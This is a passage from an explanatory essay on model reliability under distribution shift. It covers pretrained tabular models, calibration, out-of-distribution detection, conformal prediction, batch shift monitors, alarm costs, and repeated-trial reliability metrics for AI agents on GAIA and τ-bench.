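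All five low-scoring domains still match the advice, but they include Go, protein structure and ImageNet photographs, where few people would have expected a simple model to win. They also include short-range weather forecasting, though record-breaking weather is a harder case, and physics-based models are serious competitors there. In the ten high-scoring domains, simple models won six times and complex ones three times. This is weak support for the advice, because Lukas chose the domains himself and didn't formally assess the studies for bias. Some of the comparisons also don't involve deep learning. In the one on shares, splitting the money equally beat a portfolio from a mathematical optimiser.

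Lukas's practical advice is better than his scoring rule. He recommends training both a simple and a complex model, testing them on data from changed conditions, and using the complex one only if it does significantly better there.

### A kidney-injury study with the opposite result

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, compared three deep networks, boosted trees and a logistic regression, and the results seem to strongly favour the complex models. They trained the models on records from a Korean hospital with 83,085 admissions, then tested them at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on intensive-care records from Boston. Some versions used all data up to the onset of kidney injury, and others used only data from at least 72 hours earlier. The table gives AUROC.

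| Model | Original hospital, at onset | Chuncheon, at onset | Boston, at onset | Chuncheon, 72 hours before | Boston, 72 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| Recurrent network | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| Boosted trees | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.799 | 0.673 |
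| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 | 0.779 | 0.620 |

In Boston, all three deep networks scored about 0.96 at onset, compared with 0.69 for boosted trees and 0.63 for logistic regression. In Chuncheon, however, boosted trees narrowly beat the convolutional network at onset, and both boosted trees and logistic regression beat every deep network when predicting 72 hours ahead.

The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues did not formally tune any model and took their settings partly from earlier work on deep networks for clinical records. All the models used the same 51 features, but the deep networks were designed to process each patient's measurements as a sequence over time.

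The choice of patients could have made that difference more important. The study included patients with kidney injury only if they had stayed at least 96 hours, but included other patients after 24 hours. In Boston, half of all stays lasted 1.6 days or less and three-quarters lasted 2.5 days or less. A network that reads the whole sequence could therefore have identified many cases from the length of the record alone. That would help explain why the transformer did better in Boston than at the hospital where it was trained, and why all three networks did so much worse there without the last 72 hours of data. But predicting further ahead is harder anyway, and Lee and colleagues point out that patients in intensive care show stronger signs before the injury. The length of the records is a plausible explanation, but the published scores are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

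AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model with a high AUROC could still be unusable. In a simulation of continuous monitoring, with an alarm at any predicted risk above 50%, the convolutional network raised alarms for more than 98% of patients without kidney injury, compared with under 8% for the transformer. Correcting the predicted risks with data from each hospital made them much more accurate, but required local patients with known outcomes.

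### Pretraining as a substitute for local data

Lukas had tens of thousands of records to train on, as did Lee and colleagues. A developer with only a few hundred can start from a model already trained on other data.

TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs, is a neural network that makes predictions from tables. Its developers wrote a program that invents random systems of cause and effect and generates a table from each. They hid some of the answers in each table and trained the network to predict them from the remaining rows. After the network has trained on millions of these tables, a user can give it a real table of patients with known outcomes, followed by new patients, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes without further training.

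The result approximates Bayesian inference. Averaging over the possible processes φ that could have produced the user's data gives:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | data) dφ

The invented tables set the network's initial assumptions about which processes are plausible. TabPFN therefore gives a hospital general assumptions about how tabular data tends to behave, but no medical facts. With few local patients, those assumptions strongly influence the predictions. *Development and validation of an AI approach for hyperbilirubinemia assessment* states that the real table must resemble the invented ones for this to work. Its researchers considered this assumption reasonable for blood tests, whose causal relations are well understood.

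The first version of TabPFN, from 2023, handled up to 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network with 220 million parameters that handles a million rows and ranks first on the main tabular-data benchmarks. This is evidence against a simple link between a model's size and its fragility. Lukas himself recommends TabPFN, among other designs, because he defines complexity by how freely a model can fit the data.

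*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), the most informative test for data-poor settings, compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Models pretrained on tables did best on datasets with 100 to 10,000 training rows. They did worse than tuned boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on very large datasets and on grouped ones, where the test cases come from a hospital, country or customer absent from the training data. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops models pretrained on tables, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

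Prior Labs has since added synthetic tables in which the test rows come from a new group. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competitors on grouped datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but in some of these tests the company gave the model each row's group, which the standard procedure does not allow. Tuned networks still perform best on grouped data when larger tables are included.

The advantage is smaller in medicine. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that TabPFN performed about as well as strong older methods but took much longer to run. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), boosted trees beat TabPFN-3 on two large intensive-care databases, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on one and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. TabPFN-3 was ahead on diabetes and heart disease, but by less than the reported spread in the scores.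 For kidney injury, *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* found tree-based methods only slightly behind TabPFN on a held-out test, so the huge gap in Boston looks unusual.

A model's lead on held-out data can also disappear at a new site. *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* reports that TabPFN scored 0.964 and boosted trees 0.890 on patients from the original source, but on outside patients TabPFN scored 0.858 and boosted trees 0.912. The confidence intervals for the outside scores overlap widely, so the boosted trees' higher score there may be due to chance.

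*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* found that the AUROC of tabular foundation models dropped by 0.003 to 0.060 after a distribution shift. The paper's comparison of pretraining on real and synthetic tables is less reliable, because it groups Google's TabFM with the models pretrained on real data but elsewhere describes TabFM's training tables as synthetic.

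### What image and language models lend

The features that a pretrained image model computes, which are its internal measurements of a picture, can be reused for a new task. Nechaev and colleagues kept these features fixed and trained only a final layer that gives each one a weight. They estimated that detecting scarring of the lungs with an AUROC of 0.90 would take 2,545 positive training cases with a network pretrained on everyday photographs, but eight with the best network pretrained on X-rays.

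Pretraining on the text that accompanied the X-rays seems to have greatly reduced the number of cases needed. For lung masses, a network pretrained on 1.2 million medical images without text would need an estimated 156,000 cases, while the best one pretrained on a million images with text would need 53. Much of the benefit of using such a model in a hospital may therefore come from radiologists' written descriptions. Nechaev and colleagues also took their labels from radiologists' reports, all from one public collection. They state that the models were not pretrained on the labels themselves, but if pretraining included the same images and reports, the estimates are too low for a hospital whose records were not used.

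Pretraining helped little with detecting broken collarbones. No model scored above 0.74, and by the lowest estimate, reaching 0.90 would take 172,000 cases. A final layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it cannot recover a detail that pretraining taught the network to ignore. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. Such a network could classify a new disease as normal if it differs from known diseases in some other detail, and labelling more scans would not help unless the developer also retrained the features.

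Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. A doctor might supply five patient notes with the correct category for each and ask for the category of a sixth. The examples mainly show the model what the task is, and its knowledge of disease comes from its pretraining text. The method works well when the task resembles that text. Lukas objects that many important decisions depend on local and temporary facts, such as how one hospital organises its wards, which no general collection of text contains. If a hospital changed the meaning of a code last month, the model can learn of the change only from the hospital.

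### Synthetic data

Developers can also generate extra training examples by altering real ones or simulating new ones, but this adds no real-world observations. For example, a developer who makes 5,000 variants of 50 scans still has evidence from only those 50 scans.

The variants can still help by teaching the model an assumption that the developer knows to be true, but a false assumption does harm. Nechaev and colleagues flipped half of their training X-rays left to right, assuming that a mirror image has the same diagnosis. That assumption is reasonable for scarred lungs, but the flipping would teach a model to ignore a heart on the wrong side of the chest.

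Simulation works best where people know the rules. The program AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and every simulated game followed the real rules exactly. Simulated roads only approximate real ones, so training on them can cause a distribution shift, as the National Academies point out. Lukas also warns that when models learn from their own output, rare cases gradually disappear from the data. A simulator can generate a million scans of a new disease, but its designers would have to guess what the disease looks like.

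## Whether a system can tell that a case is unfamiliar

A model that misreads a new disease does less harm if it flags the scan and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Developers can build such a warning system in several ways, and many work fairly well on cases very unlike the training data. They work worst on new cases that resemble old ones, and nobody can measure in advance how often they will miss a kind of case that has not yet appeared. Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare.

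*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes inputs that differ from the training data from inputs the model is likely to get wrong. The two often coincide, but a model may read scans from a new scanner correctly and misread a faint tumour of a familiar type. An input can also contain too little evidence for any answer, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) treats this case separately from an ordinary shift in the data.

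### Confidence thresholds

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If the logits are 4 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The simplest safeguard treats the highest probability as the model's confidence and abstains, passing the case to a person, when that probability falls below a threshold such as 90%. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more cases for people.

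The threshold is meaningful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 in the example lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. Accuracy doesn't change because the labels stay in the same order.

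Softmax probabilities always add up to 100% across a model's labels. A model with only the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" must divide 100% between them, even for a photograph of a cat. Low confidence therefore shows that a case lies between known labels, not that it is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, as a result, familiar ImageNet photographs containing several objects get low confidence, while many unfamiliar pictures get high confidence. Across 14 image models, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, confidence-based methods missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

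### Confidence after a shift

In 2019, most networks were overconfident, and they became more so when the data shifted. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to two standard image collections. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets met or exceeded.

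| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less under strong distortion, and on advertising data with scrambled categories it raised the median error from 9.7 to 11.3 points. The researchers also trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. That percentage depends on how many unknown bacteria were in the mixture, but a user who relied on the stated confidence would not have known that so many answers were wrong.

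*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent network designs were underconfident on familiar pictures. A shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly cancelled this error. On the rebuilt ImageNet, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of a shift. Scaling reduced one network's calibration error on familiar pictures from 9.4 points to 1.6, but raised another's by 3.4 points under the strongest distortions.

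This improvement comes from two errors that happen to have opposite signs, and the next shift may be too large or too small for them to cancel. The results also transferred poorly to medicine. On four biomedical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, provide the broadest evidence on real shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from new scanners and tissue samples with new stains. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated after a shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of three were better still. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten original images, also helped.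 But this often worsened calibration on familiar cases, and in ensembles it often worsened calibration after a shift too.

Pretraining has not made corrections to a model's confidence reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models pretrained on satellite images and found a calibration error of 40 points under heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the error unchanged.

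### Distance from the training data

A detector can also ignore the model's answer and measure how far a new case x lies from the training cases:

A(x) = minᵢ d(x, xᵢ)

Here d is a distance, and the system raises an alarm when A(x) exceeds a limit. Averaging over several nearest neighbours makes the result less sensitive to one odd training case. Distances between raw pixels are of little use because moving an object slightly changes thousands of pixels. Developers therefore usually measure distances between the network's internal features.

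Detecting unfamiliar cases works less well than it sounds. Dietterich reports an experiment with 80 known classes of small images and 20 new classes. Two detectors based on the spacing of the features had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. Simply flagging images whose highest logit was low scored 0.72.

Dietterich's explanation is that training pushes each known class outwards from the centre of the feature space. A picture of something new activates fewer of the learned features, so it tends to stay near the centre. The logit method works because it detects missing familiar features. It would therefore accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, since the wings don't remove any familiar features, but could flag an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree. In the stream-insect project, the error rate was 20% by a simple estimate from 2011, both for new species accepted as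 known and for known ones flagged as new.

Li and colleagues demonstrate a more basic failure. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, because training had not required the network to learn a feature that separates them, and a standard distance method scored 0.537. Even when useful features exist, a developer has to find them. Choosing the best features for one known kind of novelty raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but features that helped detect one kind made others harder to detect.

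### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting parameters. Its answer is the average of their probabilities, and disagreement among them is a warning that the case may be unfamiliar. If one network assigns a scan a 100% probability of pneumonia and another assigns it 0%, the average is 50%, and all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. If both assign 50%, the average is the same, but the networks don't disagree, and the uncertainty comes from both rating the scan as ambiguous.

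Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is meant to indicate an unfamiliar case, because training should make their predictions agree on familiar cases but not necessarily on others. Ensembles performed best overall in Ovadia's experiments, and five networks provided most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement among the networks measures uncertainty about which model is right. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, and the networks can then agree about unfamiliar cases too. In a small experiment with a related Bayesian method, more training data made detection worse. The networks can also share a shortcut. In the blood-test project that took its healthy samples from students, ten networks would probably all have learned to detect age, and would have confidently agreed that healthy older men were ill. So ensembles are a good way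 to improve calibration, but agreement among their networks is weak evidence that a case is familiar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and controls how often the set misses the correct one. Suppose the company with the scan-reading model has 99 diagnosed scans, each from a different patient, that it did not use in training. The company scores each scan as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, and takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new scan, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, those are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 30%. The system can defer to a doctor whenever the set does not contain exactly one diagnosis.

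The correct diagnosis of the new scan also has a score, which is still unknown. If the 100 scans are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct diagnosis whenever the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate a, the cut-off is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

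The proof needs exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely. It does not assume the model is good, since a poor model produces larger sets. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Scans from a second hospital are generally not exchangeable with those from the first, and if their scores tend to be higher, the sets will miss more than 10% of correct diagnoses.

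Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, the long-run rate for any one sample is typically within about three points of 90%. The sets could also omit the dangerous condition every time and still reach 90%, because it affects only one patient in 100. If a patient's disease is not on the model's list, no set can contain the correct answer.

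Statisticians have extended the method to covariate shift, such as a change in the mix of patients. The weighted version weights each calibration case, and the new case, by how common such cases are in the new setting relative to the calibration data. The cut-off is the score at which the calibration cases, sorted by score, reach 90% of the total weight. This restores the 90% guarantee if the weights are correct. If the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, the calibration cases cannot reach 90%, so the set includes every diagnosis. That is a sensible response to a patient unlike any in the calibration data, but it happens only if the developer has estimated the weights well enough.

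The adaptive version needs no assumption about how the data change. It adjusts the permitted miss rate a after each case:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(0.1 − missₜ)

Here miss is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and g controls the size of the adjustment. With g = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and a success raises it by 0.001. Once a falls to zero, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so over time there must be about nine successes for each miss. If a starts at 0.1, the miss rate over 10,000 cases is within one percentage point of 10%.

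This method needs to receive the correct answer after every case. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a hospital may wait months. The correct answer must also be on the list of possible answers. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the system may miss every case in the first days of an epidemic and compensate later by giving very large sets of answers.

Developers can use the same argument to limit false alarms from a novelty detector. If the detector flags any case that lies farther away than the 95th closest of 99 familiar cases, it will flag at most 5% of new familiar cases that are exchangeable with those 99. There is no comparable guarantee for the share of novel cases it catches, because the calibration data contain none.

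### When detection can be learned

A detector usually has to learn what is unfamiliar from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if a single method, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the best result the available models allow for every combination of familiar and novel cases under consideration.

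Researchers have proved that no method can reliably tell whether a case is unfamiliar if familiar and unfamiliar cases can occur in any combination. The main obstacle is that the two kinds of case can look the same. Suppose a new disease sometimes looks exactly like pneumonia on a scan. The best policy is to flag all such scans at a hospital where the new disease is common, but to diagnose pneumonia at a hospital where it never occurs. The familiar training data may be identical at both hospitals, so no method can choose correctly at both.

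Even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, a system can't always learn to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues prove that standard fully connected networks can learn to do so only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital scans of a fixed size is finite, but too large for this to help much in practice. The results are more encouraging when novel pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

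Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the theoretical impossibility results too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a single sample size to be sufficient for every problem in a class. If the required size can vary by problem, several of the impossibility results become positive ones. This improves the theory, but developers who do not know which problem they face may still be unable to tell when they have enough data.

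### Novelties that a network does not represent

The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they represent only what training required, and the dogs that looked like cats are an example. A detector cannot flag a new object that the network represents in the same way as known ones. If every vehicle in a training set stays upright in corners, the network might have no feature for leaning. Any detector that uses the network's features would then classify a new vehicle as familiar if it differed from the others only in how it leans.

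Adding a label for "anything else" does not solve this, because somebody has to supply the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of pictures from outside its categories also reduced its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%. A hospital that trains its model to be uncertain about anything different could therefore make it less accurate on images from a new scanner.

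Testing has the same limitation as training. Once developers have collected examples of a novelty, they will usually want to train on them, and then it is no longer novel. The National Academies suggest keeping some known novelties aside for testing and plotting how detection improves as the developer trains on more kinds. But this shows how well the system will detect future novelties only if the known ones are representative of them. The National Academies conclude more generally, in Finding 3-7, that the training data must cover every important way unfamiliar cases will vary, and that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

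Suppose the company holds back 30 diseases and its detector catches them all. If future diseases were random draws from the same pool as the 30, the company could use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most about 10% of new diseases. But doctors had already discovered and photographed the 30, so future diseases may not come from the same pool.

### Large pretrained models

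Broadening the training data is again the best response to these results. Dietterich expects this to help with new objects such as the Onewheel, a motorised board with a single wheel. A model trained on many other vehicles should have features that distinguish a Onewheel from all of them, even if its training data included no Onewheels.

Li and colleagues confirm that larger and more broadly pretrained networks are better at detecting new objects, but progress is slow when the new objects resemble familiar ones. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the web, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and new objects had an AUROC below 0.95. They treat that as the upper limit for any detector using these features, but it is strictly a limit only for the simple linear classifiers they used, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Real detectors, which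 have no examples of the new objects, did considerably worse.

Newer comparisons mostly concern CLIP and similar models, which learn from pictures and their captions. A user can give CLIP a list of category names and flag pictures that match none of them well. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) finds that the match scores alone are often too unreliable for this, and gets better results by training the model to match familiar pictures and names more consistently. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on industrial photographs of a kind rarely found on the web, and that CLIP was also worse at classifying the familiar objects in those photographs. According to *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the ranking of detectors that need no training on the task does not carry over from one test to another, so a published ranking is a poor basis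 for choosing a detector for a new hospital.

### Detecting failure in batches of cases

A hospital can also test for a drop in the model's accuracy across this month's patients before their diagnoses are known, and may not need to judge each scan separately. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor built for this.

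One monitoring method first trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one. For each of many batches of familiar cases, it then samples alternative sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's ordinary answers. These rates show how much disagreement is normal. During use, the monitor computes the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the rates from familiar batches. The monitor does not need the original training data at this stage, which helps because hospitals may be unable to keep or share it.

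The table shows how often D3M and two alternatives detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that retrains models during use.

| Shift | Cases per batch | D3M | Detectron | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 50 | 69% | 82% | 64% |
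| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40% | 37% | 33% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 68% |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 14% |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 50 | 99% | 96% | 82% |

Detecting a large shift in tumour tissue from ten unlabelled pictures is impressive. The heart-disease results are much less stable. With 50 patients, D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. No method was best in every test. A method that trains a classifier to tell old data from new detected 98% of the heart-disease shifts with 50 patients, but only 4% of the shifts in the rebuilt CIFAR-10.

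A useful monitor must also ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then ran it on records from later six-month periods. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients of other ages, accuracy dropped and all the monitors detected it.

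D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. Like any monitor that doesn't use labels, D3M cannot detect errors that arise because doctors have adopted a stricter definition of a disease. A batch alarm comes too late for the patients in that batch. A single case of a new disease among 50 ordinary ones would also barely change the average. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a hospital that checks one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year, which is manageable.

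### What the alarms cost

Checking every case separately produces far more alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. About one in 54 of those 5,090 alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. In Li's tests, confidence-based methods missed an average of 60% of novel inputs at the same 5% false-alarm rate. With that miss rate, only one alarm in 126 would be correct. Checking the original detector's alarms with a second detector that has the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct alarms from one in 54 to about one in four, if the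 two made mistakes independently. They probably would not, because an odd but harmless scan is likely to trigger both.

At a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day, the original detector would flag about 51. At five minutes per scan, a doctor would spend more than four hours a day reviewing them to find one novel case. A hospital might accept this to catch a dangerous new disease early. But the doctor, who finds nothing new in 53 of every 54 flagged scans, may start to dismiss alarms quickly, a risk that hospitals also face with sepsis alerts. If the doctor dismisses half of the correct alarms, the hospital catches fewer than half of the novel cases, even though the detector flags 95% of them. Deferring to the doctor also helps only if the doctor can do better than the model, which is uncertain for a disease that no doctor has seen before.

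A car often has no time to ask anyone for help. The National Academies recommend that a vehicle that cannot identify an object ahead should slow down, approach carefully to get a better view, and keep well clear if the object might move. This is good practice when the car rarely flags an object as unfamiliar. But a car that checks its surroundings once a second with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have 180 false alarms an hour, probably in clusters, because successive views are similar. Braking for each one would annoy passengers and could cause rear-end collisions, so developers have a strong reason to make the detector less sensitive. A less sensitive detector will miss more of the objects it was meant to catch.

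## Repeated trials of AI agents on open-ended tasks

The same language model may answer legal questions, repair software and book flights. It was trained on so much text that it is hard to say which requests are unfamiliar to it, and nobody knows what mix of requests it will receive next. Researchers can still give an agent the same task several times and count its successes. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models and found that, over two years, accuracy rose a great deal but reliability improved only slightly. A model has since mastered a test built from unfamiliar puzzles, but the tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are still much shorter than those they can complete 50% of the time.

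### Requests with no known distribution

If a model is trained to recognize ten diseases in medical scans, an eleventh is clearly outside its training data. A language model's training text touches on almost every subject, so most new requests are familiar in some respects and new in others. Suppose a user asks an agent to check invoices against a tax rule that took effect last month. The model's training text covers invoices and tax rules, but not this rule. Whether the request counts as out-of-distribution depends on which of these features one compares.

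The mix of requests an agent receives is a separate problem. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that real conversations need not follow a probability distribution just because a mathematician can define one over every possible conversation. Past conversations don't establish such a distribution either, because what people type next depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the work they are doing. A claim that an agent will be right 95% of the time in open-ended use therefore needs substantive assumptions that connect the test to future interactions, and a benchmark average doesn't guarantee that accuracy unless someone can justify them.

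Even good records are hard to reuse because an agent affects the inputs it receives. A company might test a new agent by replaying last month's conversations, but each customer's second message was a reply to the old agent. If the new agent asks a different question, the recorded reply no longer fits.

Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The models did well when researchers tested them alone with complete, well-written descriptions. But people who consulted a model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources, partly because they left out necessary information when describing the scenarios to the model.

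The argument is strongest against using a single figure for a general-purpose system. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a developer may be able to defend a model of the input distribution for a narrow job, such as handling refund requests at one airline. In other cases, they recommend testing specific scenarios and making narrower claims that specify the tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions covered.

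Rabanser and colleagues reach a similar view from engineering. The classical definition of reliability depends on clear criteria for failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and they consider all three ill-defined for today's agents. Even failure is ambiguous, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. They therefore measure how agents behave on fixed sets of tasks instead of estimating the probability of failure in use.

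### Five runs of the same task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer over 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and a program checks whether the booking database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

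Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, but results can still vary because the load on a server changes how its chips round numbers. From the share p̂ₜ of successful runs on each of T tasks, they calculated outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. If its runs are independent, its chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table compares this agent with one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

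| Measure | 90% chance on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Five successes in five runs | 59% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs | 99.999% | 90% |

If average accuracy is 90% and runs are independent, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds five times in a row can be anywhere from 59% to 90%. The measure in the last row, which developers often report, is useful when a program such as a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt, but misleading when the first attempt has already had a real effect, such as issuing a refund.

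Real agents fall between these two extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Five runs give only a rough estimate for any one task, as with the five patients who had the dangerous condition. Chance variation also raises the measured consistency, so the first agent in the table would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

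*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a stricter count of repeated successes, which includes a run only if it leaves stored data correct and causes no side effects. The paper also counts handing a task to a person as reliable behaviour when the agent notices that its reasoning is incomplete, although an ordinary accuracy score would treat this as a failure.

### The other measures

Rabanser and colleagues use 12 measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency covers the agent's outcomes, actions and costs. Two measures compare which types of action the agent took in each run and in what order. A third falls as costs become more variable. If the standard deviation of an agent's costs is half their average, the agent scores e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

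To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random with 20% probability, changed the format of data, and rewrote each instruction five times in the casual style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. The score for each change is the accuracy under that change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

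For predictability, each agent stated its confidence cₜ after finishing a task, and the researchers compared this with the outcome yₜ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

predictability = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cₜ − yₜ)²

This formula rewards both calibration and discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. An agent that gives every task 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user decide which results to check.

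The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A language model judged each run and rated the severity of violations as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98 for safety. Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

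### Small gains over 24 months

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although the newer models were substantially more accurate.

| Dimension | Main results |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes still varied between runs; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Most models coped with faults and new formats; rephrased instructions still caused failures in many |
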